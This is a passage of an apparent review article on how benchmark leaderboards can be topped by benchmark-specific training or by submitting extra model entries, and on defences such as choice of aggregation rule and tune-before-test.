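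The proof shows why the rule works so well. Suppose a successful plan includes a dataset on which T started fifth and leaves out one on which it started ninth. Replacing the first with the second earns T eight points instead of four and gives any rival back at most one point, so T still wins. At least one smallest plan therefore takes all the datasets on which T ranks lowest, then all those one place higher, and so on, until it reaches a group from which it needs only some. The rule can fail only by choosing the wrong datasets from that last group.

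The factor of 1.5 is the worst case, which occurs when T ranks third on the datasets in the last group. If T ranks in position *i* there, the factor is *i*/(*i* − 1), or 1.1 when T ranks eleventh. By the same argument, on a leaderboard with 24 tasks, the rule uses at most one dataset too many if T ranks 25th or lower on that group. Most models on a leaderboard with thousands of entries probably rank that low.

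The rule ignores costs, so it can choose an expensive set when datasets differ in price. In the first example T is last everywhere, so the rule allows any four datasets, and a developer who included D5 could pay as much as 13 instead of 8. Elkind and colleagues gave a method for the Borda count that works with any prices and never costs more than twice the minimum. It works because a rival loses a point only when T gains one. If the cheapest successful plan earns T 20 points, no rival can have been more than 40 ahead, so any plan that earns T 40 points will succeed. The developer can then look for the cheapest way to gain points without tracking which rivals lose them.

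Elkind and Faliszewski (2010), in *Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management*, extended this guarantee to every rule that awards points by position. They also allowed voters with different weights, so the result covers leaderboards that weight some datasets more than others.

*Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* later showed that a fast method can come as close to the lowest cost as the user likes, but this matters more for theory than for practice. To guarantee a cost within 10% of the minimum, the method tries every possible choice for the 800 most expensive voters in the plan. Few leaderboards have anywhere near 800 datasets, so an exact solver is the better tool.

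The minimum cost is much harder to approximate under Copeland's rule. The same paper shows that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no fast method can guarantee a cost within any fixed multiple of the minimum. Passing a rival on one more dataset always raises T's Borda score, but it raises T's Copeland score only if it changes the overall result between the two, so a plan that falls slightly short may gain T nothing. This result concerns large, difficult cases, and exhaustive search is still possible for a leaderboard with few datasets.

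Bredereck and colleagues investigated which features of an election make an exact answer hard to find. They asked whether the problem becomes manageable when one particular quantity is small, even if everything else is large. Translated to leaderboards, their findings for the Borda count with a fixed price per dataset are:

| Quantity that is small | Does this make an exact solution manageable? |
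|---|---|
| Number of datasets on the leaderboard | Yes |
| Number of models on the leaderboard | Yes |
| Total number of places T must climb | Yes |
| Number of datasets T must train on | Probably not |
| Budget | Probably not |

With few datasets, the developer can try every subset. Ten datasets have 1,024 subsets and 24 have about 16.8 million, which a computer can check quickly. With 57 datasets there are too many subsets to check, so the developer needs a solver.

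The problem is easier with few models because there are few ways to order them, so many datasets must share the same order. Four models have only 24 possible orders, and in the first example D1, D2 and D4 share one. Datasets with the same order are interchangeable except for their cost, so the developer only has to decide how many to take from each group, then choose the cheapest.

If T needs to climb only a few places in total, the method can ignore most rivals. A climb of five places can take points from at most five models, so the method can leave out every rival that T will overtake through its own gains. Bredereck and colleagues note that nearly tied elections are tempting targets for bribery, and the same must be true of models just below the top of a leaderboard.

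The two negative results show that even a small set can be hard to find. Training on one dataset can raise T any number of places in that dataset's ranking, so limiting the size of the set doesn't limit how far T climbs. The search also slows very quickly as the set grows, since there are about 4.2 million sets of five among 57 datasets and 43 billion sets of ten. Bredereck and colleagues' result means that this kind of growth is probably unavoidable on the hardest leaderboards.

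Single-winner elections are also among the more tractable cases studied. *Complexity of Shift Bribery in Committee Elections* (2016) examines elections that fill several seats at once and calls the single-winner version "a relatively easy problem" by comparison.

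## Measuring how many datasets real leaderboards require

Gordienko and colleagues calculated *k* for every model on two real leaderboards, assuming a perfect score on each chosen dataset. The analysis took about two hours on a laptop, so an organiser could easily repeat it for another leaderboard.

One of the two covers MMLU. Mai and Liang (2024) introduced it in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* because developers were reporting MMLU scores inconsistently, which made them hard to compare. They tested every model with the same simple prompts and published its accuracy on each of the 57 subjects. Of the 23 models, 22 had a complete set of scores.

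The other is Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which included BIG-Bench Hard among several benchmarks. The leaderboard had 4,507 models with scores on all 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Many were close variants of each other, since the models came from only 718 namespaces (accounts on Hugging Face's website).

Neither leaderboard is still growing. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the software and leaderboards available but add no new evaluations. Hugging Face retired the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. So the results are evidence of how the aggregation rules behave on real scores, but they don't measure how easily someone could top a leaderboard today.

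### Results for a typical model

These are the median values of *k* across all target models:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | BIG-Bench Hard, one model per namespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 21 (88%) |

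On both leaderboards, a typical model would have to train on far more datasets under mean win rate than under any other rule. Gordienko and colleagues compared the rules model by model and found that mean win rate typically required training on 25.5 more MMLU subjects and 8 more BIG-Bench Hard tasks than the arithmetic mean did.

The other three rules don't have a consistent order. The arithmetic mean is the easiest to top on MMLU, but on BIG-Bench Hard it requires one more task than the median or pairwise majority. Those two rules never require more than about half the datasets, and the typical BIG-Bench Hard model is already at that limit, which is 12 tasks. A model at the limit may be just below the leaders or at the very bottom.

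The last column accounts for the many model variants on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Gordienko and colleagues kept only the model with the highest mean score from each namespace and repeated the calculation with the remaining 718 models. The medians hardly changed. They also estimated how much the results depend on which developers were on the leaderboard by repeatedly drawing random samples of namespaces. For MMLU, this gave 95% intervals of 13 to 22 subjects under the arithmetic mean and 41 to 50 under mean win rate. The intervals are wide because few developers were on that leaderboard, but they don't overlap.

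### How many models could reach the top cheaply

An organiser has more reason to worry about models that could reach the top with a few datasets than about typical ones. This table gives the share of models that could do it with at most five or ten:

| Rule | MMLU, up to 5 | MMLU, up to 10 | BIG-Bench Hard, up to 5 | BIG-Bench Hard, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.6% | 31.8% | 0.98% | 19.3% |
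| Median | 9.1% | 13.6% | 1.04% | 15.5% |
| Pairwise majority | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33% | 6.2% |
| Mean win rate | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.49% | 3.4% |

The MMLU leaderboard has 22 models, so 4.5% is one model, and it must be the current leader, which needs no training. So no other model could take first place by training on five subjects under mean win rate or pairwise majority, while two others could under the arithmetic mean.

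On BIG-Bench Hard, about 15 models (0.33%) can reach the top by training on only a few tasks under pairwise majority, compared with about 22 (0.49%) under mean win rate, although the intervals for the two overlap. The order reverses at ten tasks. For 34 of the 4,507 models, mean win rate requires fewer tasks than pairwise majority, and for 15 it requires fewer than the arithmetic mean. Pairwise majority is harder to satisfy when a model is close behind in average rank but loses to one particular rival on most tasks.

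Gordienko and colleagues also looked separately at the quarter of models with the highest mean scores. Their median values of *k* are:

| Rule | MMLU (6 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (1,127 models) | One model per namespace (180 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Median | 9.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Pairwise majority | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| Mean win rate | 21 | 18 | 13 |

Mean win rate still requires the most datasets, but by a smaller margin than for typical models. On MMLU it requires 21 subjects instead of 44.5, only three more than pairwise majority.

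Larger models tend to score higher, so they also tend to need fewer tasks. The medians for BIG-Bench Hard by number of parameters are:

| Parameters | Models | Arithmetic mean | Median | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 billion | 774 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| 3 to 8 billion | 1,186 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 8 to 15 billion | 2,108 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 15 to 40 billion | 243 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 19 |
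| Over 40 billion | 196 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a developer who can afford to train a large model would thus need about half as many tasks as one with a small model. However, the table doesn't account for the higher cost of training a large model on each task.

### Counting questions instead of datasets

Some datasets are much larger than others, so Gordienko and colleagues repeated the calculation with the number of test questions as the cost of each dataset. The median cost of the cheapest sufficient set was:

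| Rule | MMLU (14,042 questions) | BIG-Bench Hard, one model per namespace (5,761 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2,307 (16%) | 3,011 (52%) |
| Median | 2,652.5 (19%) | 2,761 (48%) |
| Pairwise majority | 3,592 (26%) | 2,761 (48%) |
| Mean win rate | 8,446 (60%) | 5,011 (87%) |

On MMLU, every required share of questions is well below the corresponding share of subjects, because the developer can choose small subjects and avoid the largest. Pairwise majority, for example, requires half the subjects but only a quarter of the questions. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks are similar in size, so choosing small ones makes little difference.

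These totals are low in absolute terms. Even under mean win rate, the typical target would need only about 8,400 MMLU questions, most of them a sentence or two with four short answers. The whole benchmark is a single public download, so a developer who has it can add another subject with little extra effort, which makes requiring more subjects a weak defence. Requiring more datasets is a stronger defence when each one has a separate owner or needs its own data collection, or when an auditor is likely to notice a large number of contaminated datasets.

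### If training doesn't produce perfect scores

The advantage of mean win rate over the arithmetic mean depends on how far training raises the target's scores. A perfect score usually puts the target well ahead of the best rival, and only the arithmetic mean increases with the size of that lead.

In the four-model example, suppose that training puts T only just ahead of the best rival on each chosen dataset. T still needs four datasets under mean win rate. Under the arithmetic mean, its gains on D1 to D5 shrink to 0.20, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.35, so it also needs four, up from two with perfect scores. Topping the leaderboard now has a higher total cost under the arithmetic mean, where the only sufficient set of four is D1, D2, D3 and D5 at 13, than under mean win rate, where D1 to D4 are enough at 8.

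The same thing happens with real scores. HELM's more recent leaderboards report mean scores, among them Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) and a leaderboard for tasks with very long inputs, HELM Long Context, which Stanford CRFM published in September 2025. HELM Long Context has 11 models and five tasks. Applying the formulas for *k* to its published scores gives these medians:

| Score after training | Arithmetic mean | Mean win rate |
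|---|---|---|
| Perfect on each chosen task | 1 | 3 |
| Just above the best existing score | 4 | 3 |

If training could produce perfect scores, any of the seven models ranked second to eighth could top the leaderboard by mean score after training only on summarising novels, because no model scores above 0.176 on that task. But the task is scored by how closely the wording matches a reference summary, so a model would have to memorise the references to get close to 1. If training could only bring a model just past the current best on each task, a typical model would need to train on four of the five tasks to lead by mean score, and three to lead by mean win rate.

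In the second case, GPT-4.1 is first on three of the five tasks and close to first on another. When one model leads on almost every dataset, matching it on half of them closes only part of the gap in mean scores, and the target model has no lead on the other datasets to make up the rest.

Which case is more realistic depends on what data the developer has. Models have memorised public test sets almost perfectly, but training on similar data has usually produced much smaller gains. The results for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard therefore support mean win rate as a defence against training on the test set, but they are weak evidence about training on the test task.

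### What normalization changes

A low *k* can mean that a target is close to the leader or that it can make very large gains on a few datasets. To separate these effects, Gordienko and colleagues divided each *k* by a reference value. For the arithmetic mean, the reference is roughly the number of datasets the target would need if it made its average gain on each. For mean win rate, it is the equivalent number against the rival furthest ahead. A ratio close to 1 means that choosing datasets carefully does little to reduce the number needed.

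For example, T needs two datasets under the arithmetic mean. Its average gain per dataset is 0.49, so it would need three average datasets to gain the required 1.05. The normalized value is therefore 2/3, or 0.67. Under mean win rate, every dataset is equally useful against A, so the value is 1.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Median | 0.45 | 0.50 |
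| Pairwise majority | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Mean win rate | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Mean win rate still gives the highest values after normalization, but its lead over the arithmetic mean is smaller, especially on BIG-Bench Hard, where the typical *k* is 69% higher under mean win rate but the typical normalized value is only 14% higher. On MMLU, choosing subjects carefully reduces the number the developer must train on much more under the arithmetic mean, because some subjects offer unusually large gains.

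A normalized value of 0.50 under the median or pairwise majority isn't directly comparable with 0.81 under the arithmetic mean, because the rules use different references. For the median, the reference is the number of datasets on which training could take the target past the threshold. For pairwise majority, it is the number on which the target loses to at least one of the rivals it still has to beat. The original *k* measures how much training a developer must do.

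### When datasets resemble each other

The calculation also assumes that training on one dataset has no effect on the others, which is doubtful for subjects of the same benchmark. MMLU's subjects share a multiple-choice format, and practice with other multiple-choice questions is enough to raise MMLU scores. A model trained on 16 subjects would probably also do better on the remaining 41, so the true *k* may be lower under every rule.

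The number of datasets required also depends on whether a leaderboard scores MMLU's subjects together or separately. For efficiency, HELM Lite uses only five of the 57 subjects and combines them into one score, so a developer could cover its whole MMLU component by training on those five. On a leaderboard that gives each subject its own column, five subjects would be less than a tenth of the total.

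### The answer depends on which other models are present

Suppose six new models join the four-model example, each ranking below A, B and C but above T on every dataset. T and the leader are unchanged.

| Rule | *k* with 4 models | *k* with 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Pairwise majority | 3 | 3 |
| Mean win rate | 4 | 5 |

Under mean win rate, A now has 44 Borda points instead of 14, because it beats all six newcomers on all five datasets. If T trains on four datasets, it earns nine points on each, 36 in total, but A falls only to 40, so T has to train on the fifth dataset as well. Three newcomers would have been enough to make the fifth dataset necessary. If the newcomers had all finished below T, *k* would have stayed at 4, since T and A would have gained the same number of points.

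The other rules compare T with the strongest rival or with each rival separately, so models that are weaker than the leader on every dataset do not affect *k*. An organiser who adds many mediocre models to a leaderboard could therefore report a higher *k* under mean win rate without making the tests harder to train for.

This may explain part of the difference between the two versions of BIG-Bench Hard. When Gordienko and colleagues kept one model per namespace, the median *k* for the top quarter fell from 18 to 13 under mean win rate and from 9 to 7 under the arithmetic mean. The leader by mean score stayed on the leaderboard, so no individual model's *k* changed under the arithmetic mean, and the fall from 9 to 7 came entirely from a different, stronger group of targets. The larger fall under mean win rate probably also came from removing thousands of models that ranked between the targets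 and the top.

On a crowded leaderboard, a small change in score can also change rank a lot. Suppose the six newcomers are all within 0.01 of T on every dataset, and training on some datasets raises T's scores on the others by slightly more than 0.01. T then passes all six even on datasets it hasn't trained on, and *k* under mean win rate returns from 5 to 4. The same increase adds at most about 0.01 to T's arithmetic mean, which is too little to matter under that metric.

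### Why HELM changed its rule

HELM's developers have used both rules. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) chose mean win rate for *HELM Lite* because some of its ten scenarios measured exact answers and others measured overlap with a reference text, and they considered an average of different measures hard to justify. They also acknowledged that a mean win rate can't be interpreted without knowing which models are in the comparison.

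In March 2025, a new leaderboard called HELM Capabilities used mean scores instead of mean win rates. Gordienko and colleagues report that the change was made because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are included, and because small variations in scenario scores can affect it too much.

HELM Long Context illustrates the second reason. On its task of finding specific items in a long conversation, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.216, Llama 4 Maverick 0.215 and GPT-4.1 0.214. If GPT-4.1 had scored 0.003 more, it would have risen from fourth place to second and gained 0.18 in win rate on that task, but its mean score would have risen by only 0.0006. The task has just 100 test items, so such a difference could easily be chance.

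But the original objection to averaging still applies. Scores for summarising novels range only from 0.110 to 0.176, while scores on one question-answering task range from 0.35 to 0.70. The gap between the best and worst models changes the overall mean by 0.013 for summarising, compared with 0.07 for the question-answering task. Summarising therefore has little influence on the ranking of models that haven't trained on the test, yet a developer can make some of the largest gains there by training a model to memorise the references.

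Neither of HELM's reasons concerned benchmark-specific training. Gordienko and colleagues propose robustness as another criterion, which would favour mean win rate if perfect scores are a realistic threat.

### Diverse leaderboards are less stable

An organiser can't avoid instability just by choosing between scores and ranks. Zhang and Hardt measured instability on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They first calculated each benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if every dataset ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

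For the win-rate benchmarks, the researchers ranked the top fifth of models alone, then searched for the set of weaker models that would change that ranking most when added. On more than half the benchmarks, at least one model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. HELM's accuracy ranking had 67 models, so its top fifth had 13, and a move of half the length would be six places. The search was approximate, so the largest possible changes may be larger than those it found.

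Adding models can't affect an average score, so Zhang and Hardt used a different test for benchmarks that rank models by their average. They calculated how the ranking would change if the organiser replaced some of a dataset's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that dataset without changing their expected order, much like giving the dataset less weight. With the worst choice of changes, one of the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard moved about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, the largest move was a third of the ranking's length.

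In both groups, more diverse benchmarks were generally less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for average scores and 0.61 for win rates. The win-rate correlation may be lower partly because the researchers had to estimate missing scores.

The two kinds of instability give developers different opportunities, because a developer can't change a dataset's answer key or weight but may be able to submit another model.

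Adding varied datasets to measure more skills can also make a leaderboard easier to top under mean win rate. In the earlier example with hundreds of models, T beat half its rivals on every dataset and had to train on 90% of the datasets to catch a leader with a mean win rate of 0.95. If rankings differ so much across datasets that the leader's mean win rate is only 0.70, T has to train on just 40%. Real leaderboards sometimes have many specialists. On HELM Lite in 2023, Liang and colleagues found that at least six different models each came first on at least one scenario.

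### Entering extra models

A developer can use the dependence on other models deliberately. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026) studied this on leaderboards where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. These leaderboards turn the votes into ratings with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which in effect ranks models by Borda count.

The method adds a model C that usually loses to the target A but beats A's rival B. People who prefer A to B will tend to rank them A, C, B, which widens A's lead. Those who prefer B to A will tend to rank them B, A, C, which helps A and B equally. A therefore gains on B even though nobody's preference between the two has changed.

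Fleisig and colleagues simulated the method on more than 100,000 votes on 55 models from LMArena, a public leaderboard. For each target, they added ten copies of the existing model whose duplication would help it most. The target usually rose by one to seven places, and the largest rise was from 19th to 4th. Models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to raise.

They did not test this on the live leaderboard, whose main ranking has more than five million votes. The number of manipulated votes or entries needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data. The simulation also assumed that each copy would win and lose exactly as the original did.

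On a leaderboard that ranks by mean win rate, a developer could combine extra entries with training. In the four-model example, suppose the developer also submits slightly worse copies of the trained T, such as versions saved earlier in the same training run. Each copy finishes just behind T on every dataset, but A beats the copies only on the datasets where T hasn't trained.

| T trains on | Training cost | Copies needed to reach the top |
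|---|---|---|
| D1, D2, D3, D4 | 8 | 0 |
| D1, D2, D4 | 4 | 1 |
| D1, D4 | 2 | 3 |
| D1 | 1 | 10 |

With one copy, for instance, T has 14 Borda points and A has 13. The developer's budget of 5 is too small to win under mean win rate by training alone, but is enough with one copy. Copies would not help T under the arithmetic mean, the median or pairwise majority.

Leaderboards that accept many submissions from one developer are the most exposed to benchmark-specific training. The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged more than six models per namespace, but this isn't evidence that anyone submitted them to influence the ranking. Ranking by average score would have made such an attempt useless.

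### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on what developers can do. If the test questions are public and the organiser decides which models to include, mean win rate makes a typical developer train on the most datasets. If anyone can submit models, that advantage may disappear. If the questions are private and developers can make only modest gains, a leaderboard ranked by arithmetic mean may be at least as hard to top as one ranked by mean win rate.

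Pairwise majority is a reasonable compromise for open leaderboards, since extra entries can't change the comparison between two existing models. The strongest MMLU models needed nearly as many subjects under pairwise majority as under mean win rate. Its main drawback is that it may not produce a winner, though on both leaderboards that Gordienko and colleagues studied, one model beat every other in a majority contest.

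An organiser who wants to keep win rates can limit the number of similar submissions. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives more weight to wins by strong models. This version reduced the largest rise caused by extra entries from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Another option is to calculate every model's win rate against a fixed panel of reference models, so that new entries can't affect other models' results. With A, B and C as the panel in the example, T would have to train on all five datasets, and adding copies of T would not help. However, organizers would have to replace the panel regularly, because once several models beat all its members on every dataset, their win rates would be identical.

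## When rival developers train on the benchmark too

The calculations so far hold rivals' scores fixed, but a developer who loses first place has a good reason to train on the benchmark too. In the four-model example, T's developer can spend 4 on D1, D2 and D4 and lead under the arithmetic mean, with scores totaling 3.70 against A's 3.60. Suppose A's developer faces the same costs and can also reach perfect scores. Training A on D1 alone costs 1 and raises its total to 3.80, which T's developer cannot match within a budget of 5.

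Suppose also that first place is worth 6 to each developer, second place is worth nothing, and the developers of B and C do not train.

| T's developer | A's developer | Leader | Who would do better by changing plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends nothing | Spends nothing | A | T's developer, by spending 4 to take first place |
| Spends 4 | Spends nothing | T | A's developer, by spending 1 to take it back |
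| Spends 4 | Spends 1 | A | T's developer, by saving the 4 |
| Spends nothing | Spends 1 | A | A's developer, by saving the 1 |

The last change leads back to the first row, so the cycle repeats. This competition has no **Nash equilibrium**, a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If first place were worth only 3, T's developer would not try to take it, and the first row would be an equilibrium.

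### A game between developers

Chen and colleagues analyse this kind of competition on a single benchmark. Their game has two stages:

1. The evaluator announces how it will test the models, including how much training, if any, it will give every model before scoring.
2. The developers choose, all at the same time, how much effort to put into training for the benchmark.

Each model has an underlying capability θ, which the developers know and the evaluator does not. Its score *v*(θ, *e*) depends on this capability and on the effort *e*, which could be the number of training examples. The model in place *r* earns its developer a reward *R*ᵣ, such as publicity or new users, so the developer's payoff is:

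*R*ᵣ − *c*(*e*)

The cost *c*(*e*) of effort *e* is convex. A developer has no fixed budget and stops when the cost of more effort would exceed its benefit. The evaluator wants the final ranking to match the models' underlying capabilities.

Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about how scores respond to effort:

- With equal effort, a more capable model scores higher.
- Each further unit of effort raises a score by no more than the one before, and the score approaches a limit.
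- A weaker model needs more effort than a stronger one to reach the same score, and this difference does not shrink as the score rises.

To check these assumptions, they trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a common-sense test in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for capability. Each model trained for up to 3,000 steps, with eight examples per step, and they fitted this curve to its scores:

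log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = α + β log(1 + *e*)

Here *s* is the score, rescaled to run from 0 at the model's lower limit to 1 at its upper limit. α sets the starting point, and β measures how much the model benefits from training. The curves fitted well. As the third assumption requires, the 3-billion-parameter model needed more extra training to match the 7-billion one at 88% accuracy than at 86%. Results on eight other benchmarks were mostly similar, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, no amount of further training let a smaller model catch up with a larger one.

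The assumptions fit training on similar data better than training on the test set, because a weak model that memorises the answers can score almost 100%, as the tiny BART models did on parts of HELM-lite. A more capable model may then have no lead.

Diminishing returns can still appear when developers mix test questions with other data. *Gaperon* (2025) describes French and English language models that their developers deliberately trained on test sets in the last stage of pretraining. Test data had to make up 16% of the mixture before the 8-billion-parameter model matched Qwen2-7B's average score, and larger shares added less and less. The model's writing also got slightly worse.

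### When the competition can settle

Chen and colleagues first prove that if an equilibrium exists, it ranks the models by capability. Suppose a weaker model were ahead of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer could overtake it with no more benchmark-specific training than the weaker model's developer is using to stay ahead. If the higher rank is worth that effort, the stronger model's developer should train more, and if it isn't, the weaker model's developer should train less. Either way, one of them would change plan, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

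They also prove that no developer spends anything in equilibrium. The weakest model is last, so its developer has no reason to spend. The next-weakest model then stays ahead of it without spending, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up to the leader.

The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which no developer trains for the benchmark. It exists exactly when the following is true of every place below first:

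*c*(*e*ᵣ) ≥ *R*ᵣ₋₁ − *R*ᵣ

Here *e*ᵣ is the least effort the model in place *r* needs to pass the one directly above it. If overtaking takes less effort than the extra reward is worth at even one place, there is no equilibrium. Longer jumps need no separate check, because the third model needs at least as much effort to pass the first as the third needs to pass the second and the second needs to pass the first, combined.

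The condition depends on where the rewards are concentrated. If only first place earns a reward, all that matters is how much effort the runner-up would need to overtake the leader. If the top ten models earn equal rewards, what matters is how much effort the 11th-place model would need to reach the top ten. Rewards that decline gradually give every developer less reason to train for the benchmark. Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that flat rewards or small reward gaps help produce an equilibrium, although their paper says in places that they prevent one.

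Chen and colleagues also claim more in their abstract than their theorem proves. They write that no Nash equilibrium exists on current benchmarks, and they kept this wording for ICML 2026. The theorem requires at least one place where overtaking is profitable, but they did not measure the rewards on any real leaderboard. It also covers only **pure strategies**, in which each developer chooses a definite amount of effort. An equilibrium may still exist if developers choose their effort at random.

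The condition is most likely to fail where models have very similar scores. Chen and colleagues give as examples benchmarks that most leading models have nearly mastered, such as MMLU, and very hard ones on which every model does badly at first, such as Humanity's Last Exam. On such a leaderboard, the ranking at any moment might depend mainly on who trained on the benchmark most recently.

The result also depends on reward jumping when a score rises slightly. In the contest studied by Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026) in *Performance Manipulation*, scores are partly random and contestants don't know each other's ability. A little more effort therefore improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win, and the contest has a pure-strategy equilibrium. In *Gaperon*'s game about contamination, developers settle on either no contamination or the same positive amount, depending on the costs and the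 risk of detection.

Qiu and colleagues also reach a different conclusion about large prizes. Their contestants divide their effort between creative work, which benefits from ability, and mechanistic work, such as trying many settings. Competition leads the less able contestants to do too much mechanistic work, but concentrating rewards on the top performers encourages everyone to do more creative work. In Chen and colleagues' game, developers can only train for the benchmark, so a larger prize for first place cannot encourage anything more useful.

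### Giving every model the same preparation

The evaluator can even out differences in developers' preparation by fine-tuning every model on the same benchmark data, a method called **tune-before-test**. Zhang and colleagues, who call it train-before-test, wanted to know whether it would make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks.

They tested 61 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. They first scored each model as released, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 tuned models. Each tuned model was the best of three training runs with different settings.

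They compared two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| | As released | After common tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average τ between NQ-Open and the other benchmarks | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
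| Variation in scores explained by one common factor | 70% | 86% |

If there are no ties, an average τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average, and 0.76 means about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Benchmarks could agree on a wrong ranking, so their agreement alone does not show that tuning reveals capability. But Zhang and colleagues found two further signs that it does. The common factor rose with the computing power used for pretraining. Among models without instruction training, those that predicted ordinary text better before tuning tended to rank higher on the benchmarks afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. The text dated from 2025, after the models were released, so it could not have been in their training data.

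The evidence is weaker for models that are nearly equal, as the contenders for first place on a leaderboard often are. Many of the 61 models differ greatly in size, which makes them easy to rank. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Their results therefore apply to benchmarks where common tuning works as intended.

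### Why common tuning discourages extra training

Chen and colleagues argue that tune-before-test also changes developers' incentives. If the evaluator gives every model Δ units of training, a developer who adds *e* units gets a score of *v*(θ, Δ + *e*). Every model has already made the easy gains, so overtaking a rival takes more effort. Under the three assumptions, this effort never falls as Δ rises, so if some amount of common tuning makes overtaking unprofitable, any larger amount does too.

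They used the fitted Winogrande curves to estimate how much extra training it would take to change the ranking:

| Common tuning (steps) | Change in the ranking | Extra steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The easiest one | 18 |
| 500 | The 7-billion-parameter model overtakes the 14-billion one | 5,890 |
| 3,000 | The easiest one | 384,668 |

Without common tuning, 18 training steps (144 examples) would be enough. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, a developer would need about 3.1 million examples.

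The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data. Chen and colleagues' longest training run was 3,000 steps, and the curve extends to about 128 times that. Scores also change very little near their limits, so a small error in the fitted curve could greatly change the estimated number of steps. The experiment is much better evidence that overtaking becomes difficult than that it takes any particular number of steps.

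### How much common tuning is enough?

An evaluator may need far less than 3,000 steps. Chen and colleagues estimate the amount for a developer who would spend up to 1,000 units of effort to move up one place. Their calculation uses two numbers from the fitted curves:

- Without common tuning, the weaker model needs about 13.7 units of effort to overtake.
- The weaker model's β is about 0.33 times the stronger model's, so it benefits much less from training. They call this ratio γ.

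The reward is worth 1,000 / 13.7, or about 73 times the effort of overtaking. The tuning required is roughly this number raised to the power γ:

Δ ≈ (1,000 / 13.7)^0.33 ≈ 4

The answer is small because the effort of overtaking rises steeply with common tuning. After Δ units, it is approximately:

(1 + 13.7) × (1 + Δ)^(1/γ) − (1 + Δ)

With γ at 0.33, the exponent 1/γ is about 3, so four units of common tuning raise the effort needed to overtake from 13.7 units to about 1,900, which is more than the reward is worth.

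The estimate is very sensitive to γ, however:

| γ | Common tuning needed (units) |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 31 |
| 1 | 73 |

Close rivals probably benefit from training at similar rates, so their γ may be near 1. They may also need much less than 13.7 units to overtake each other, which would further increase the tuning the evaluator needs. If γ is 1 and the initial effort is 1 unit, the evaluator would need about 1,000 units of tuning, as much as the reward is worth.

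Four units also look too few for the Winogrande models. Chen and colleagues apply the formula to the pair they consider hardest to stabilise. But because they assume that γ is never above 1, the formula implies that the effort needed to overtake grows at least in proportion to 1 + Δ. If the 7-billion-parameter model needs 5,890 steps to overtake after 500 steps of common tuning, it would need at most about 60 after four. Raising this to 1,000 would take roughly 80 to 150 steps of common tuning, or about 700 to 1,200 examples. That is still little work for each model, so modest tuning might be enough even though the paper's estimate is probably too low.

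### What limits tune-before-test in practice

Tuning every model on a large leaderboard is expensive. Tuning the 4,507 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard separately for each of the 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks would take more than 100,000 training runs. Zhang and colleagues reply that evaluators could use fewer benchmarks, because models' ranking on one benchmark predicts their ranking on the others better after tuning. Evaluators could also save money by tuning only the models near the top.

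Many benchmarks have no training data, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that new ones provide some. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents an alternative, a reinforcement learning method that needs no separate training set. Like ordinary fine-tuning, the method made rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely. On a reasoning benchmark, it was more stable than fine-tuning.

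Both methods require the evaluator to train the model, which is difficult when a company keeps its model's weights private. Only some companies offer fine-tuning as a service. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies and hope that tune-before-test will encourage them to make their models easier to tune. Until then, a leaderboard that required it would have to leave out many commercial models.

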